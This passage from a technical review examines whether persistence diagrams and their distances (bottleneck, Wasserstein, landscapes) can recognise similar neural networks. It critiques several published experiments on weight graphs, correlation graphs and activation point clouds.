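Some filtrations on a point cloud have no such guarantee. Witness complexes use a small set of landmarks as vertices and use the remaining data to determine which simplices enter. Chazal and colleagues give an example with landmarks at 0 and 1 on a line, which form a single component from threshold 0 onwards. Adding landmarks at $-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, very close to the old ones, splits the complex into two components at every threshold from $\delta$ to just below $1-\delta$.

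### When the vertices are neurons

Two networks with the same architecture have neuron graphs with the same vertices and edges, so the theorem of Cohen-Steiner and colleagues applies directly. If each edge enters the filtration at a threshold set by its weight, the bottleneck distance between two training checkpoints of one network is at most the largest change in any edge's threshold. The bound also holds for networks trained from different seeds, but it may be large because neurons in the same position have different functions. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change a diagram, so the bound still holds under the renumbering that makes it smallest, but using that tighter bound requires finding the renumbering.

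The theorem does not apply to networks of different sizes because they have no shared complex. Some neurons of the larger network have no counterpart in the smaller one, so the difference $f-g$ is undefined. Adding dummy neurons to the smaller network would produce a shared complex, but the bound would depend on the thresholds chosen for when each dummy neuron and its edges enter the filtration.

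The Gromov–Hausdorff version is more flexible. The interleaving argument of Chazal and colleagues doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it also works for dissimilarities that are not true distances. The dissimilarity must be symmetric, and each point must be at least as similar to itself as to any other point. One minus the absolute correlation of two neurons' activations, the measure used by Corneanu and colleagues, meets both conditions. A correspondence can pair one neuron of a narrow network with several neurons of a wide one, so the two diagrams will be close if the wide network contains only slight variations on the narrow network's neurons.

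This guarantee is weak in practice. All finite bars lie between 0 and 1 on this scale, so the bottleneck distance never exceeds 0.5. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if some correspondence has a distortion below 0.5. Finding one requires working out which neurons in one network resemble which neurons in the other, which the diagrams were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Bounds for the Wasserstein distance

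The theorems so far limit only the bottleneck distance. For the Wasserstein distance, Skraba and Turner proved a counterpart in their 2020 paper, which compares two functions $f$ and $g$ on the same finite complex $K$:

$$W_p\bigl(D(f), D(g)\bigr) \le \left(\sum_{\sigma\in K} |f(\sigma)-g(\sigma)|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

As before, the proof moves the thresholds gradually from $f$ to $g$. Between crossings, each simplex determines the birth or death of at most one point, so the total movement of the points is at most the total movement of the simplices. The bound holds whether a point's movement is measured by the larger of its changes in birth and death or by the two combined, because the first measure never gives a larger distance than the second. Because $W_p$ falls as $p$ rises, a bound on $W_1$ is the strongest and a bound on the bottleneck distance is the weakest.

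The stability bound on $W_1$ is weak when there are many simplices, because it sums over them. Suppose two models are given the same 250 inputs, and every pairwise distance differs by 0.01 between the models. The bottleneck distance is then at most 0.01. For $W_1$ between the $H_0$ diagrams, the sum over 31,125 edges gives a bound of about 311. For loops, the sum also includes 2,573,000 triangles, which raises the bound to about 26,000.

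For components a more careful count gives a much better result. Only 249 edges at a time join components, and each of the 249 finite bars moves by at most 0.01, so $W_1$ is at most 2.49. For $n$ shared inputs and a largest difference of $\varepsilon$, the general bound is

$$W_p \le (n-1)^{1/p}\,\varepsilon$$

The number of inputs therefore enters the guarantee as well as the distance itself.

Skraba and Turner also looked for a bound on Vietoris–Rips diagrams that depends only on how far the points move. For $p=1$, and for two clouds of equal size in the same $d$-dimensional space, it implies

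$$W_1 \le C_{d,k} \sum_i \|x_i - y_i\|$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are matching points and $k$ is 0 for components and 1 for loops. The constant $C_{d,k}$ is the largest number of births and deaths that moving a single point can affect, in any cloud of any size.

This constant is finite for components. If two edges from the same point form an angle of less than 60 degrees, the distance between their far ends is less than the length of the longer edge. The two ends of the longer edge are therefore already connected when it enters, so it cannot cause a death. In the plane, this means at most six edges at any point can cause a death. The limit grows exponentially with the dimension, but in a cloud of 250 points no point has more than 249 edges.

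Skraba and Turner proved that the constant for loops is at most 18 in the plane, but that no finite constant exists in three or more dimensions. Their counterexample places many thin rectangles on a sphere of radius $r$, with one extra point at the centre. The long sides of the rectangles are slightly shorter than $r$ and the diagonals slightly longer, so each rectangle forms a loop just before threshold $r$. At $r$ the centre connects to all the corners and fills every loop. Moving the centre can therefore change the deaths of all the loops, however many there are. The layers of real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so any bound for loops must grow with the number of inputs. Skraba and Turner give such a bound, but its constant for $W_1$ is about two billion for clouds of 250 points.

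Some papers claim more than this. Skraba and Turner describe an earlier Wasserstein theorem, for functions that cannot change faster than a fixed rate, as one of the most misunderstood and miscited results in the field. It has the form

$$W_p \le C^{1/p}\, \|f-g\|_\infty^{\,1-k/p} \qquad \text{for } p \ge k$$

where $k$ is now a number for which the sum of the $k$-th powers of all bar lengths stays below a fixed limit for every such function on the space. Skraba and Turner showed that $k$ must be at least the dimension $d$ of the space. They cover the space with small cone-shaped bumps, each of which produces a bar as long as the bump is high. Halving the height makes room for about $2^d$ times as many bumps, which multiplies the sum by $2^{d-k}$. If $k$ is less than $d$, the sum grows without limit as the bumps shrink.

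The theorem therefore does not bound $W_1$ or $W_2$ when the data have many dimensions, although authors cite it for that. In a space of 768 dimensions, $p$ would have to be at least 768. For two diagrams with 249 finite bars each, $W_{768}$ is within 1 per cent of the bottleneck distance, so the theorem would add almost nothing to bottleneck stability. Other common mistakes are to apply the theorem to Vietoris–Rips filtrations and to conclude from it that the diagram changes at most in proportion to the data.

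Stability of the diagrams does not automatically carry over to their summaries. Skraba and Turner proved that no constant times a power of $W_p$ bounds the area between two persistence landscapes, or any other distance that integrates a finite power of the gap between them. Shortening a bar from (0, 100) to (0, 99.9) changes the diagram by 0.1 and the landscape by an area of 5.0. Shortening a bar from (0, 1000) to (0, 999.9) also changes the diagram by 0.1, but it changes the landscape by an area of 50. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* states that landscapes have stability properties similar to those of the diagrams, which is true when the distance is the largest vertical gap between two landscapes.

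The counterexample requires bars of unlimited length. If all births and deaths lie between 0 and $L$, the area is at most $L$ times $W_1$. $L$ is 1 in the diagrams of Pérez-Fernández and colleagues, so the area for their landscapes never exceeds $W_1$.

A persistence image is a sum of contributions, one from each bar. Skraba and Turner showed that such a summary can have a bound proportional to $W_p$ only when $p=1$. This is because repeating a bar $m$ times multiplies its contribution to the summary by $m$, but multiplies its distance from the empty diagram by only $m^{1/p}$.

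### Upper bounds work in one direction

Each of these theorems gives an upper bound on the distance between diagrams, so a large distance is informative. If two models have the same inputs and the bottleneck distance between their diagrams is 3, then the models' distances for at least one pair of inputs differ by 3 or more. If the inputs are different, the same bottleneck distance implies a Gromov–Hausdorff distance of at least 1.5. Mathematicians also use the theorem to find lower bounds on the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, although these can be below the true distance. *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (Balitskiy, Coskunuzer and Mémoli, 2024) reports that the lower bounds for the distance between spheres are not tight.

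A small distance between diagrams does not imply that the clouds are similar. Suppose one layer places 250 inputs along a straight line, each one unit from the next. Another layer places one input at the origin and the other 249 one unit away from it, each along a different axis. In both clouds, all the points are separate until threshold 1, when they merge into a single component, so both $H_0$ diagrams contain the bar (0, 1) 249 times and (0, ∞) once. Neither cloud ever has a loop, so both $H_1$ diagrams are empty. The bottleneck distance is therefore 0 for both $H_0$ and $H_1$. But the ends of the line are 249 units apart, while no two points in the second cloud are more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so any correspondence between the clouds has a distortion of at least 247.

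Cohen-Steiner and colleagues likewise warned that two geometric shapes with close diagrams need not be nearly congruent. Exchanging inputs between clusters can also leave a diagram unchanged. A diagram distance can therefore show that two representations differ, but no stability theorem implies that they are alike when the distance is small.

A large distance may reflect a difference that doesn't affect the network's outputs. Multiplying a cloud by $c$ multiplies every birth and death by $c$. If a layer's activations grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink tenfold, the outputs stay the same. But if the original cloud was the four corners of the unit square, the bottleneck distance between the old and new $H_0$ diagrams is 5. This is consistent with the theorem, because the square's diagonals grow from 1.41 to 14.1, which makes the bound 12.7.

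The bound of 12.7 in that example is also useless, because the bottleneck distance can never exceed half the longest finite bar, which is 5 for components. The bound is useless whenever the largest difference between corresponding distances exceeds half the longest bar. One unusual pair of inputs among 31,125 is enough to cause this, and random noise in thousands of dimensions can shift every distance at once. Experiments are then needed to find out whether similar networks have similar diagrams.

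## Do diagrams of weight and neuron graphs recognise similar networks?

In the most direct test, Pérez-Fernández and colleagues (2021) scored whole networks by the persistence diagrams of their trained weights. These diagrams contain little more than a list of weight magnitudes, which makes the results less encouraging than they first look. Other researchers included activations in the graphs, which solves some of the problems, but few compared networks of different sizes.

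### The 2021 experiment

Pérez-Fernández and colleagues used multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron has an edge to each neuron of the next layer and to no others. In their graph, each bias also adds a vertex with an edge to its neuron. An edge with weight $w$ enters the filtration at the threshold

$$t(w) = \max\left(1 - \frac{|w|}{w_{\max}},\ \zeta\right)$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest absolute weight in the network. The constant $\zeta$ is 0.000001 and keeps the threshold above zero, because a zero would stand for a missing edge. Strong weights therefore enter early, and a weight of zero would enter at 1. If a weight was negative, they reversed the direction of its edge.

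The experiments used five data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), Reuters news articles on 46 topics, and Wikipedia sentences in seven languages. Each data set had 19 network configurations, each trained from five seeds. The base configuration had two layers of 512 neurons. The others changed one thing at a time: the width, the number of layers, the number of classes or the order of the input features.

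The scores are distances between heat vectorisations, silhouettes and landscapes, so the experiment did not test the bottleneck or Wasserstein distance.

The networks with reordered inputs were the control, since the order of the inputs should make no difference. The table shows the average distance within three of the groups, normalised separately for each data set.

| Data set | Heat: input order | Heat: width | Heat: depth | Silhouette: input order | Silhouette: width | Silhouette: depth |
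|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.029 | 0.513 | 0.363 | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.268 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.031 | 0.538 | 0.177 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.259 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.024 | 0.541 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.389 |
| Languages | 0.016 | 0.286 | 0.440 | 0.070 | 0.150 | 0.337 |
| Reuters | 0.017 | 0.400 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.110 | 0.160 |

The control distances are the smallest in every row. But the heat distances between networks of different widths are 17 to 24 times as large as the control distances, even though all the networks learned the same task. For silhouette distances, the ratio is 1.5 to 3.5. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues report that the distances grew steadily with width and the number of layers, and they count this sensitivity to architecture as a strength. But this sensitivity is hard to reconcile with their aim of a score that does not depend on the architecture.

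Persistence landscapes did not separate the control from the rest. On CIFAR-10, the average landscape distance was 0.31 for reordered inputs and 0.19 for different widths. The researchers concluded that landscapes were not helpful for comparing networks.

Pérez-Fernández and colleagues also compared the control networks of all five data sets with each other. The silhouette distances were small within each data set and larger between data sets, so each data set formed a clear block. Subtracting one weight matrix from another gave large differences even among the control networks. They concluded that their method allows "comparisons to be based on the function they approximate".

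### What a weight graph's diagram contains

A loop can die only if triangles fill it in, and a triangle needs three vertices with an edge between every two of them. In a multilayer perceptron, edges run only between consecutive layers, so two neighbours of a neuron are never connected to each other and the graph has no triangles. Each new edge therefore either joins two components, so that one of them dies, or closes a loop that never dies.

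The edges that join components form a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total entry value that connects all vertices. If all vertices enter at 0 and infinite deaths become 1.0, as in the 2021 experiment, a tree edge with weight $w$ gives the component bar $(0, t(w))$, and any other edge gives the loop bar $(t(w), 1)$. Together, the two diagrams are therefore the list of normalised weights, divided into tree edges and other edges.

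A connected graph with $V$ vertices and $E$ edges has $V-1$ tree edges and $E-V+1$ loops. Two fully connected layers of 512 neurons have 1,024 vertices and 262,144 edges, so there are 1,023 tree edges and 261,121 loops. The architecture alone determines these numbers. Ballester and colleagues similarly note in their survey that the size of the homology of a network without weights is just a combination of width and depth.

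Two steps in the 2021 method have no effect because its complexes contain no triangles. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues computed homology up to $H_3$, but without triangles $H_2$ and $H_3$ are always empty. They also reversed negative edges, because changing the sign of a weight changes what a network does, but the direction of an edge affects only which triangles and larger simplices exist. Two networks whose weights differ only in sign therefore have identical diagrams, even if their outputs are completely different.

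The diagrams contain some, but very little, information about the wiring, because the wiring determines which weights belong to the tree. Suppose, for example, that two neurons each have an edge to each of three others, and that the six edges enter at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. Four edges belong to the tree and two close loops. If the first four edges form a tree, the loops are born at 0.5 and 0.6. If the fourth edge closes a loop, the fifth has to connect the last neuron, and the loops are born at 0.4 and 0.6. The 720 ways of arranging the six weights therefore produce only two different pairs of diagrams.

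The same holds for two layers of 512 neurons. Every arrangement of the weights between them removes 1,023 weights from the same list and leaves the rest as loops, so rearranging them can change the births of at most 1,023 of the 261,121 loops, or 0.4 per cent.

This probably also explains why width had such a large effect on the heat distances. Going from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer multiplies the number of edges between two hidden layers by 64. A heat vectorisation sums a contribution from every bar, so it grows with the number of bars, while a silhouette doesn't because it is an average.

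### Shared function or similar weights?

The control experiment is weaker than it looks. Reordering a multilayer perceptron's input features only renumbers its input neurons, and renumbering neurons never changes a diagram. Training on reordered inputs is therefore much like training on the original inputs from a new seed. The small control distances show that the seed has little effect on the list of weight sizes, as one would expect for networks with the same layers and training procedure.

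The clear blocks for the five data sets have a similar problem, because the networks differed in more than their task. The output layer had 10 neurons for the three image data sets, 46 for Reuters and 7 for languages, and the inputs also differed in size. MNIST and Fashion MNIST could have been compared fairly, since both consist of small greyscale images in 10 classes. But Pérez-Fernández and colleagues put a pre-trained convolutional network in front of the perceptrons for Fashion MNIST but not for MNIST.

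Shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network would be a simple control to help settle whether the score measures function. Each layer keeps the same weight values, but the network can no longer do its task. If the distance between a trained network and its shuffled copy is as small as the distance between two trained networks, the score reflects the sizes of the weights and does not measure function. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues do not report such a test.

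Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, did run this control on a closely related measure. Neural persistence, which Rieck and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks at one pair of consecutive layers at a time. If $T$ is the spanning tree that the strongest weights form, and the weights lie between 0 and 1 after dividing by the largest, then

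$$NP_p = \left(1 + \sum_{w \in T} (1-w)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The terms $1-w$ are the lengths of the component bars, and the extra 1 is the length of the infinite bar, cut off at 1. Neural persistence is therefore twice the $p$-Wasserstein distance between the layer's $H_0$ diagram and an empty diagram. Users divide each layer's neural persistence by its theoretical maximum and average the results over the layers.

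Girrbach and colleagues trained networks with two to four layers, hidden widths from 50 to 650 and two activation functions on three image data sets, with 20 networks for each combination. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and compared neural persistence before and after. In layers not connected to the input, shuffling made no statistically detectable difference in any combination. The changes were mostly below 0.02, about as much as neural persistence varies between seeds. In the first layer, shuffling made a detectable difference in 60 of 72 combinations, probably because trained networks concentrate large weights on the most informative inputs.

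In deep networks, neural persistence mostly measures the variance of the weights. It was roughly linear in the logarithm of that variance. Rieck and colleagues had proposed stopping training when neural persistence stops growing. Girrbach and colleagues found that the variance works about as well for this, although training lasted two epochs longer on average.

This does not prove that the 2021 scores would fail the same test. Neural persistence is a single number per layer and uses only components, while Pérez-Fernández and colleagues used the whole network and included loops. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), which represents each neuron's incoming weights as one point in a cloud, treats the result of Girrbach and colleagues as a reason to add scale controls and simple baselines, but does not assume that its own method has the same weakness. But the loops in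 a weight graph can hardly depend on the wiring, as the count above shows, and the experiments suggest that the components don't depend on it much either beyond the first layer. The 2021 distances are therefore probably not good evidence of shared function.

The result of a follow-up by the same group may have a similar explanation. In *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) measured the diagram distance between consecutive states of a network during training and found that it correlates with validation accuracy. But the stability theorem limits this distance by the largest change in any edge's threshold, so the distance has to shrink as the weights settle, and accuracy usually levels off at about the same time.

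Watanabe and Yamana, whose work Ballester and colleagues review, deal with differences in architecture more directly. They connect neurons in distant layers according to the strongest path between them, so their complexes do have triangles. They still found plain diagrams not entirely suitable for comparing architectures, so they pruned each network's weakest weights before computing the diagrams. After pruning, the number of short bars correlated well with overfitting.

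Girrbach and colleagues reduce each network to a table with one row per input neuron and one column per output neuron. They rate each path through the network by its weakest weight, and each entry is the rating of the best path between the two neurons. For 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the spanning tree of this table always has 793 edges, whatever the width and depth of the hidden layers. Networks of different sizes that share a task would therefore have diagrams with the same number of bars. However, Girrbach and colleagues used the method to detect corrupted images, not to measure distances between networks.

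### Same function, different diagram

Shuffling shows that networks with different functions can have nearly the same diagram. The reverse also happens. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron has incoming weights $u$, bias $b$ and an outgoing weight $v$, then for any $c > 0$

$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(c\,(u \cdot x + b)\bigr) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x + b)$$

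Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by $c$ and dividing all outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

Rescaling a single neuron changes the diagram and can move almost every bar. Suppose the largest weight in a network is 1, and one neuron's largest incoming weight is 0.5. With $c = 10$, that weight becomes 5 and is now the largest in the network. The normalisation then divides all weights by 5, so an edge of weight 0.5 elsewhere in the network enters at 0.9 instead of 0.5. Every loop bar from an untouched weight shrinks to a fifth of its length. The 2021 method drops bars shorter than 0.01, so it would now discard the loops of all untouched weights below 0.05, rather than only those below 0.01.

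Networks trained in the same way may rarely differ this much, but networks trained in different ways could. Standardising the weights of each layer, as Girrbach and colleagues do, does not help when only one neuron in the layer has a different scale. A better remedy would be to work from the first layer to the last, dividing each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector and multiplying its outgoing weights by that length.

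### Weight times activation

In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton gave the edge from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ the weight $|w_{u \to v} h_u|$, where $h_u$ is the activation of $u$ for one input. (Attribution graphs use a similar product, but between features instead of neurons.) The filtration adds edges from the strongest to the weakest, and the diagram records only connected components. Including the activation removes half of the rescaling problem. The factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel on a neuron's outgoing edges, but the weights of its incoming edges are still multiplied by $c$.

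The researchers trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and a variant of the larger network AlexNet on CIFAR-10. For each image they recorded which edges made up the components and how long the components lasted. A simple classifier given only this information identified the class of an MNIST image 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the network itself. They also altered images slightly so that the networks misclassified all of them. The classifier still identified the true class of 70 to 83 per cent of these images.

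That classifier relied on the identity of the edges, which two different networks do not share. The diagrams alone contain less information, but they do reflect the input to some extent. In one of the networks, the Wasserstein distance between the diagrams of an original image and its altered version grew almost in proportion to the largest change in any pixel, for most images. However, all of these comparisons are between inputs to a single network. Gebhart and his co-authors suggest that one could compare networks through the input features that their components represent, but they did not try it.

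Later work on these graphs also mostly makes comparisons within a single network. Ballester and colleagues describe a score called topological uncertainty. For a new input, it compares each layer's sorted spanning-tree weights with the average for training inputs of the same predicted class. A large difference suggests that the prediction is unreliable. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses activation graphs for a similar purpose. Topological uncertainty can also be used to select the model with the lowest average score for a new data set. The candidates can have different architectures because each is compared only with its own behaviour on training inputs, but the scores do not measure how similar the candidates are to each other.

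### Correlations between neurons

Correlation graphs solve the rescaling problem, because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant does not change its correlation with any other neuron. They also put all networks on the same scale, since each edge weight is one minus an absolute correlation and so lies between 0 and 1.

Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, used such graphs to predict how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. They studied 96 networks of one design, trained on CIFAR-10, and 54 of another, trained on photographs of house numbers. The networks within each group differed in depth and other settings. For each network, they recorded activations on 2,000 training images, sampled 3,000 neurons, favouring highly active ones, and computed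 the diagrams. They repeated the sampling 20 times.

Sampling a fixed number of neurons makes networks of different sizes comparable, because every $H_0$ diagram then has the same number of bars. The researchers summarised each diagram by simple statistics, such as the average and standard deviation of its births and deaths, and used these in a linear regression instead of computing distances between diagrams. The regression explained 56 per cent of the variation in the gap for the first group and 93 per cent for the second, compared with 97 and 95 per cent for the best competing method.

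Depth strongly influenced these results. In a plot of average death against the gap, the networks clustered by depth. In the second group, a higher average $H_0$ death went with a smaller gap among networks of the same depth, but with a larger gap when all depths were pooled. Since depth itself affects the gap, the regression may have succeeded partly because its inputs indicate depth. A diagram distance between networks of different depths could easily have the same problem.

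Correlation graphs can reveal differences in behaviour between networks with the same architecture. Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and 70 with a hidden backdoor, which makes a network misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the input. Components died significantly earlier on average in the networks with a backdoor.

### Functional connectomes

The best evidence that diagram distances can recognise similar networks comes from *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (Songdechakraiwut and Wu, 2025). In brain research, a functional connectome is a map of which regions are active together. Songdechakraiwut and Wu's version is a complete graph of the hidden neurons, with absolute correlations as edge weights. They remove edges from the weakest to the strongest, without filling in triangles.

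The diagrams are therefore again a list of edge weights split in two, this time by design. As the edges disappear, components split off and loops break. For $M$ neurons, the $M-1$ edges of the maximum spanning tree give the births of components, and the remaining $1 + M(M-3)/2$ edges give the deaths of loops. With 192 neurons, that is 191 births and 18,145 deaths. Each bar then has only one finite endpoint, so the best matching simply pairs the values in order of size. If $b_i$ and $b'_i$ are the sorted births of two networks,

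$$W_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{M-1} |b_i - b'_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

and the same formula applies to the deaths of loops. Sorting replaces the search for a matching, which makes the exact distance practical for graphs with thousands of neurons.

For each of MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, Songdechakraiwut and Wu trained 80 networks with the same architecture. Twenty had no regularisation, and each of the other sixty used batch normalisation, dropout or an $L^2$ penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting. Average test accuracy was the same for all four training methods, at 98, 89 and 76 per cent on the three data sets. The researchers then sorted the 80 networks into four clusters by distance alone. The table shows the purity of the clusters, which is the share of networks trained with the most common method in their cluster.

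| Distance | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form Wasserstein | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Wasserstein, Vietoris–Rips loops | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Sliced Wasserstein, Vietoris–Rips loops | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Bottleneck, Vietoris–Rips loops | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Correlations compared neuron by neuron | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Networks that shared a training method were mostly closer to each other than to other networks, even though their seeds differed. The Wasserstein distance did better than the bottleneck distance on all three data sets, which suggests that the many small differences between diagrams are informative here.

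In a second study, Songdechakraiwut and Wu built a separate connectome for each class of images in each network and sorted the resulting 200 connectomes into ten clusters. Clustering with the closed-form distance gave purities between 0.46 and 0.57. They give 0.1 as the score for random clusters, but purity is the share of connectomes that belong to the most common class in their cluster, so random groups of 20 would score about 0.2.

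The neuron-by-neuron baseline is weak, because the networks had different seeds and their neurons do not correspond. A fairer baseline would be the sorted list of all correlations, without the split into tree and loops. The tree contains only about 1 per cent of the edges in a graph of 192 neurons, so this list might do nearly as well. If dropout, for example, only makes neurons less correlated overall, a histogram of the correlations would detect it. This objection applies less to the Vietoris–Rips diagrams, because triangles fill in their loops and the deaths depend on which neurons are correlated with each other.

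None of these comparisons involved networks of different sizes. The closed-form distance requires both networks to have the same number of neurons, because each bar is infinite in one direction and an unmatched bar would make the distance infinite. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) applies the same formula to different classes within one layer, where the number of neurons is always the same. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) compares a model with itself from one training epoch to the next. It uses a software function that treats the sorted values as a probability distribution and would also accept lists of different lengths.

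That would make the distance finite for networks of different sizes, but width would still affect it. A neuron in a wide network has more neurons to correlate with, so its strongest correlation tends to be higher by chance. If the activations are independent noise on 1,000 inputs, a neuron's strongest correlation is typically about 0.09 with 191 other neurons and about 0.12 with 4,095. The spanning tree consists largely of these strongest correlations, so its weights would rise with width even if the networks had learned nothing. Drawing the same number of neurons at random from each network would remove this effect, but none of these studies measured diagram distances between correlation graphs this way.

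## Do diagrams of activation point clouds recognise similar layers and models?

In experiments, the distances between diagrams of activation point clouds barely changed from one training seed to the next, and researchers have used them to track a model during fine-tuning. Researchers don't yet know whether the distances can match models from different families, because nearly every experiment compares a network with itself or with others of the same architecture.

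### From a network to a diagram

The experimenter first chooses a set of inputs, runs them through the network and copies the output of one layer. The same layer can give two quite different clouds depending on whether activations are copied before or after its nonlinear function, because ReLU, for example, turns all negative activations into zeros. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, copy them after the function because they expect the differences between classes to show up there. Świder recorded activations from the convolutional network VGG19 before the function.

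The next choice is how to get a single vector for each input, since a language model produces one vector per token and a convolutional layer produces one per position in the image. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues, 2022) kept the longest vector from each image. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues) kept the vector for the last token of each prompt. Pooling the last 16 tokens instead removed most of the difference between models fine-tuned on different data.

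Software such as Ripser computes the Vietoris–Rips diagram from the distances, usually Euclidean, between the vectors. Some researchers compute only $H_0$, which describes clusters. Athreya and Rosen do so because they want to know whether a layer separates its classes, whereas a loop would describe the shape of a single class. The last step is to compute a distance between the diagrams of two layers.

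| Study | Networks | One cloud | Vector for each input | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purvine and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | Position with the longest vector | Sliced Wasserstein |
| Świder | VGG19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a vision transformer | Up to 500 images of one CIFAR-100 class | Whole layer output, or the transformer's class token | Bottleneck |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Four language models | 160 prompts, drawn from 250 | Last token | 2-Wasserstein |

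### One architecture, 100 seeds

Purvine and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18 networks from different seeds and evaluated the sliced Wasserstein distance with Ding and colleagues' specificity and sensitivity tests.

To test specificity, Purvine and colleagues took one layer of network A and computed its distance to every layer of A, then to every layer of another network B. For layer 9, the two lists of distances had a correlation of 0.907, averaged over the 99 other networks. The average over all layers of A was 0.910. Heat maps of the distances within A and between A and B looked almost identical, and they concluded that the distance is highly specific.

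A correlation of 0.9 does not guarantee that the matching layer is the nearest. Suppose layer 2 of A is at distances 3, 0, 2 and 5 from the four layers of its own network, and at distances 3, 1.2, 1 and 5 from those of B. The correlation is 0.90, but the nearest layer of B is the third instead of the second. The similar heat maps suggest that such mismatches were rare. Świder's summary of the result is that matching layers of two networks are closer to each other than different layers of the same network are.

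The layers may have been so easy to recognise because the architecture and training procedure give each layer a typical scale, whatever the seed. If the layers' clouds differed only in size, every seed would produce the same heat map and the correlation would be 1. The average distance between two images in each layer would then identify the layer as well as a diagram does. Purvine and colleagues left a thorough comparison with other similarity measures to future work.

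To test sensitivity, Purvine and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer's point cloud until its persistence diagram had moved further than its average distance to the same layer's diagrams in the 99 other networks. How much they had to delete depended heavily on the layer's depth. They call this behaviour non-standard and offer only speculative explanations.

The diagram distances have a weakness that could contribute. Deleting a principal component can bring points closer together but never move them apart, so $H_0$ bars can only get shorter. Suppose all bars have length 1 and shrink to length $s$. Matching each old bar with a new one contributes $1-s$ to $W_1$, while leaving both unmatched contributes $(1+s)/2$, so the distance per bar is

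$$\min\left(1-s,\ \frac{1+s}{2}\right)$$

If all bars start at length 1, the Wasserstein distance per bar rises to 0.67 when they have shrunk to a third, then falls to 0.5 as the cloud collapses to a single point. A fully collapsed layer therefore scores as closer to the original than one that has kept a third of its size. The bottleneck distance reaches 0.5 when the bars have halved and stays there. The sliced distance barely changes once the bars are below a third. Real bars differ in length, so the pattern is less exact in practice, but a distance that stops growing under heavy damage is poorly suited to this test.

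All 100 networks had the same architecture, layers and training data, so the experiment is a good baseline for how far apart two diagrams can be when only the starting weights differ. It provides no evidence on whether diagrams can be used to match a layer of ResNet-18 to its counterpart in a network with a different architecture.

### Four architectures, compared one at a time

Świder concluded in his 2024 thesis that models with similar architectures tend to have similar topology, and that one can tell a model's family from its diagrams. But he reports bottleneck distances only between diagrams from the same architecture, comparing classes, layers, or states of training. He based his conclusion about different architectures on looking at the diagrams and on boxplots of their contents.

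The number of $H_1$ and $H_2$ bars jumps in the last stage of both ResNets, but not in VGG19. In the vision transformer, the typical number of $H_1$ bars drops from about 500 in the middle blocks to about 300 in the last one. The diagrams of different architectures also had different scales, even though Świder normalised every activation vector, so a raw bottleneck distance between them would partly measure scale.

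The distances within each architecture are useful for another reason, because they show how much of a distance is sampling noise. Świder built two diagrams for each class from separate sets of images. He then compared the average distance between diagrams of the same class with the average over all pairs of diagrams, nearly all of which come from different classes. These are his figures without outlier removal:

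| Layer | $H_0$, same class | $H_0$, all pairs | $H_1$, same class | $H_1$, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, Conv 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.03 |
| VGG19, Conv 12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| VGG19, Conv 16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, Stage 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-18, Stage 4 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the first stage of ResNet-18, swapping the images for others of the same class changes the diagram of connected components by a distance of 0.15, about 70 per cent of the average over all pairs. In the last stage, the loop diagrams do not distinguish between classes at this precision. Anyone who compares two models on different images has to subtract this kind of noise, which differs from layer to layer, before interpreting the score.

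Using more images does not reliably help. Świder took subsets of 50 to 500 images and compared each subset's diagram with that of all 500. In the last layers, the distance between the loop diagrams fell slightly until about 250 images and then stayed flat. In VGG19, the diagrams of 100 training images resembled those of 100 test images more closely than those of 500 training images. The number of images therefore mattered more than whether the network had been trained on them.

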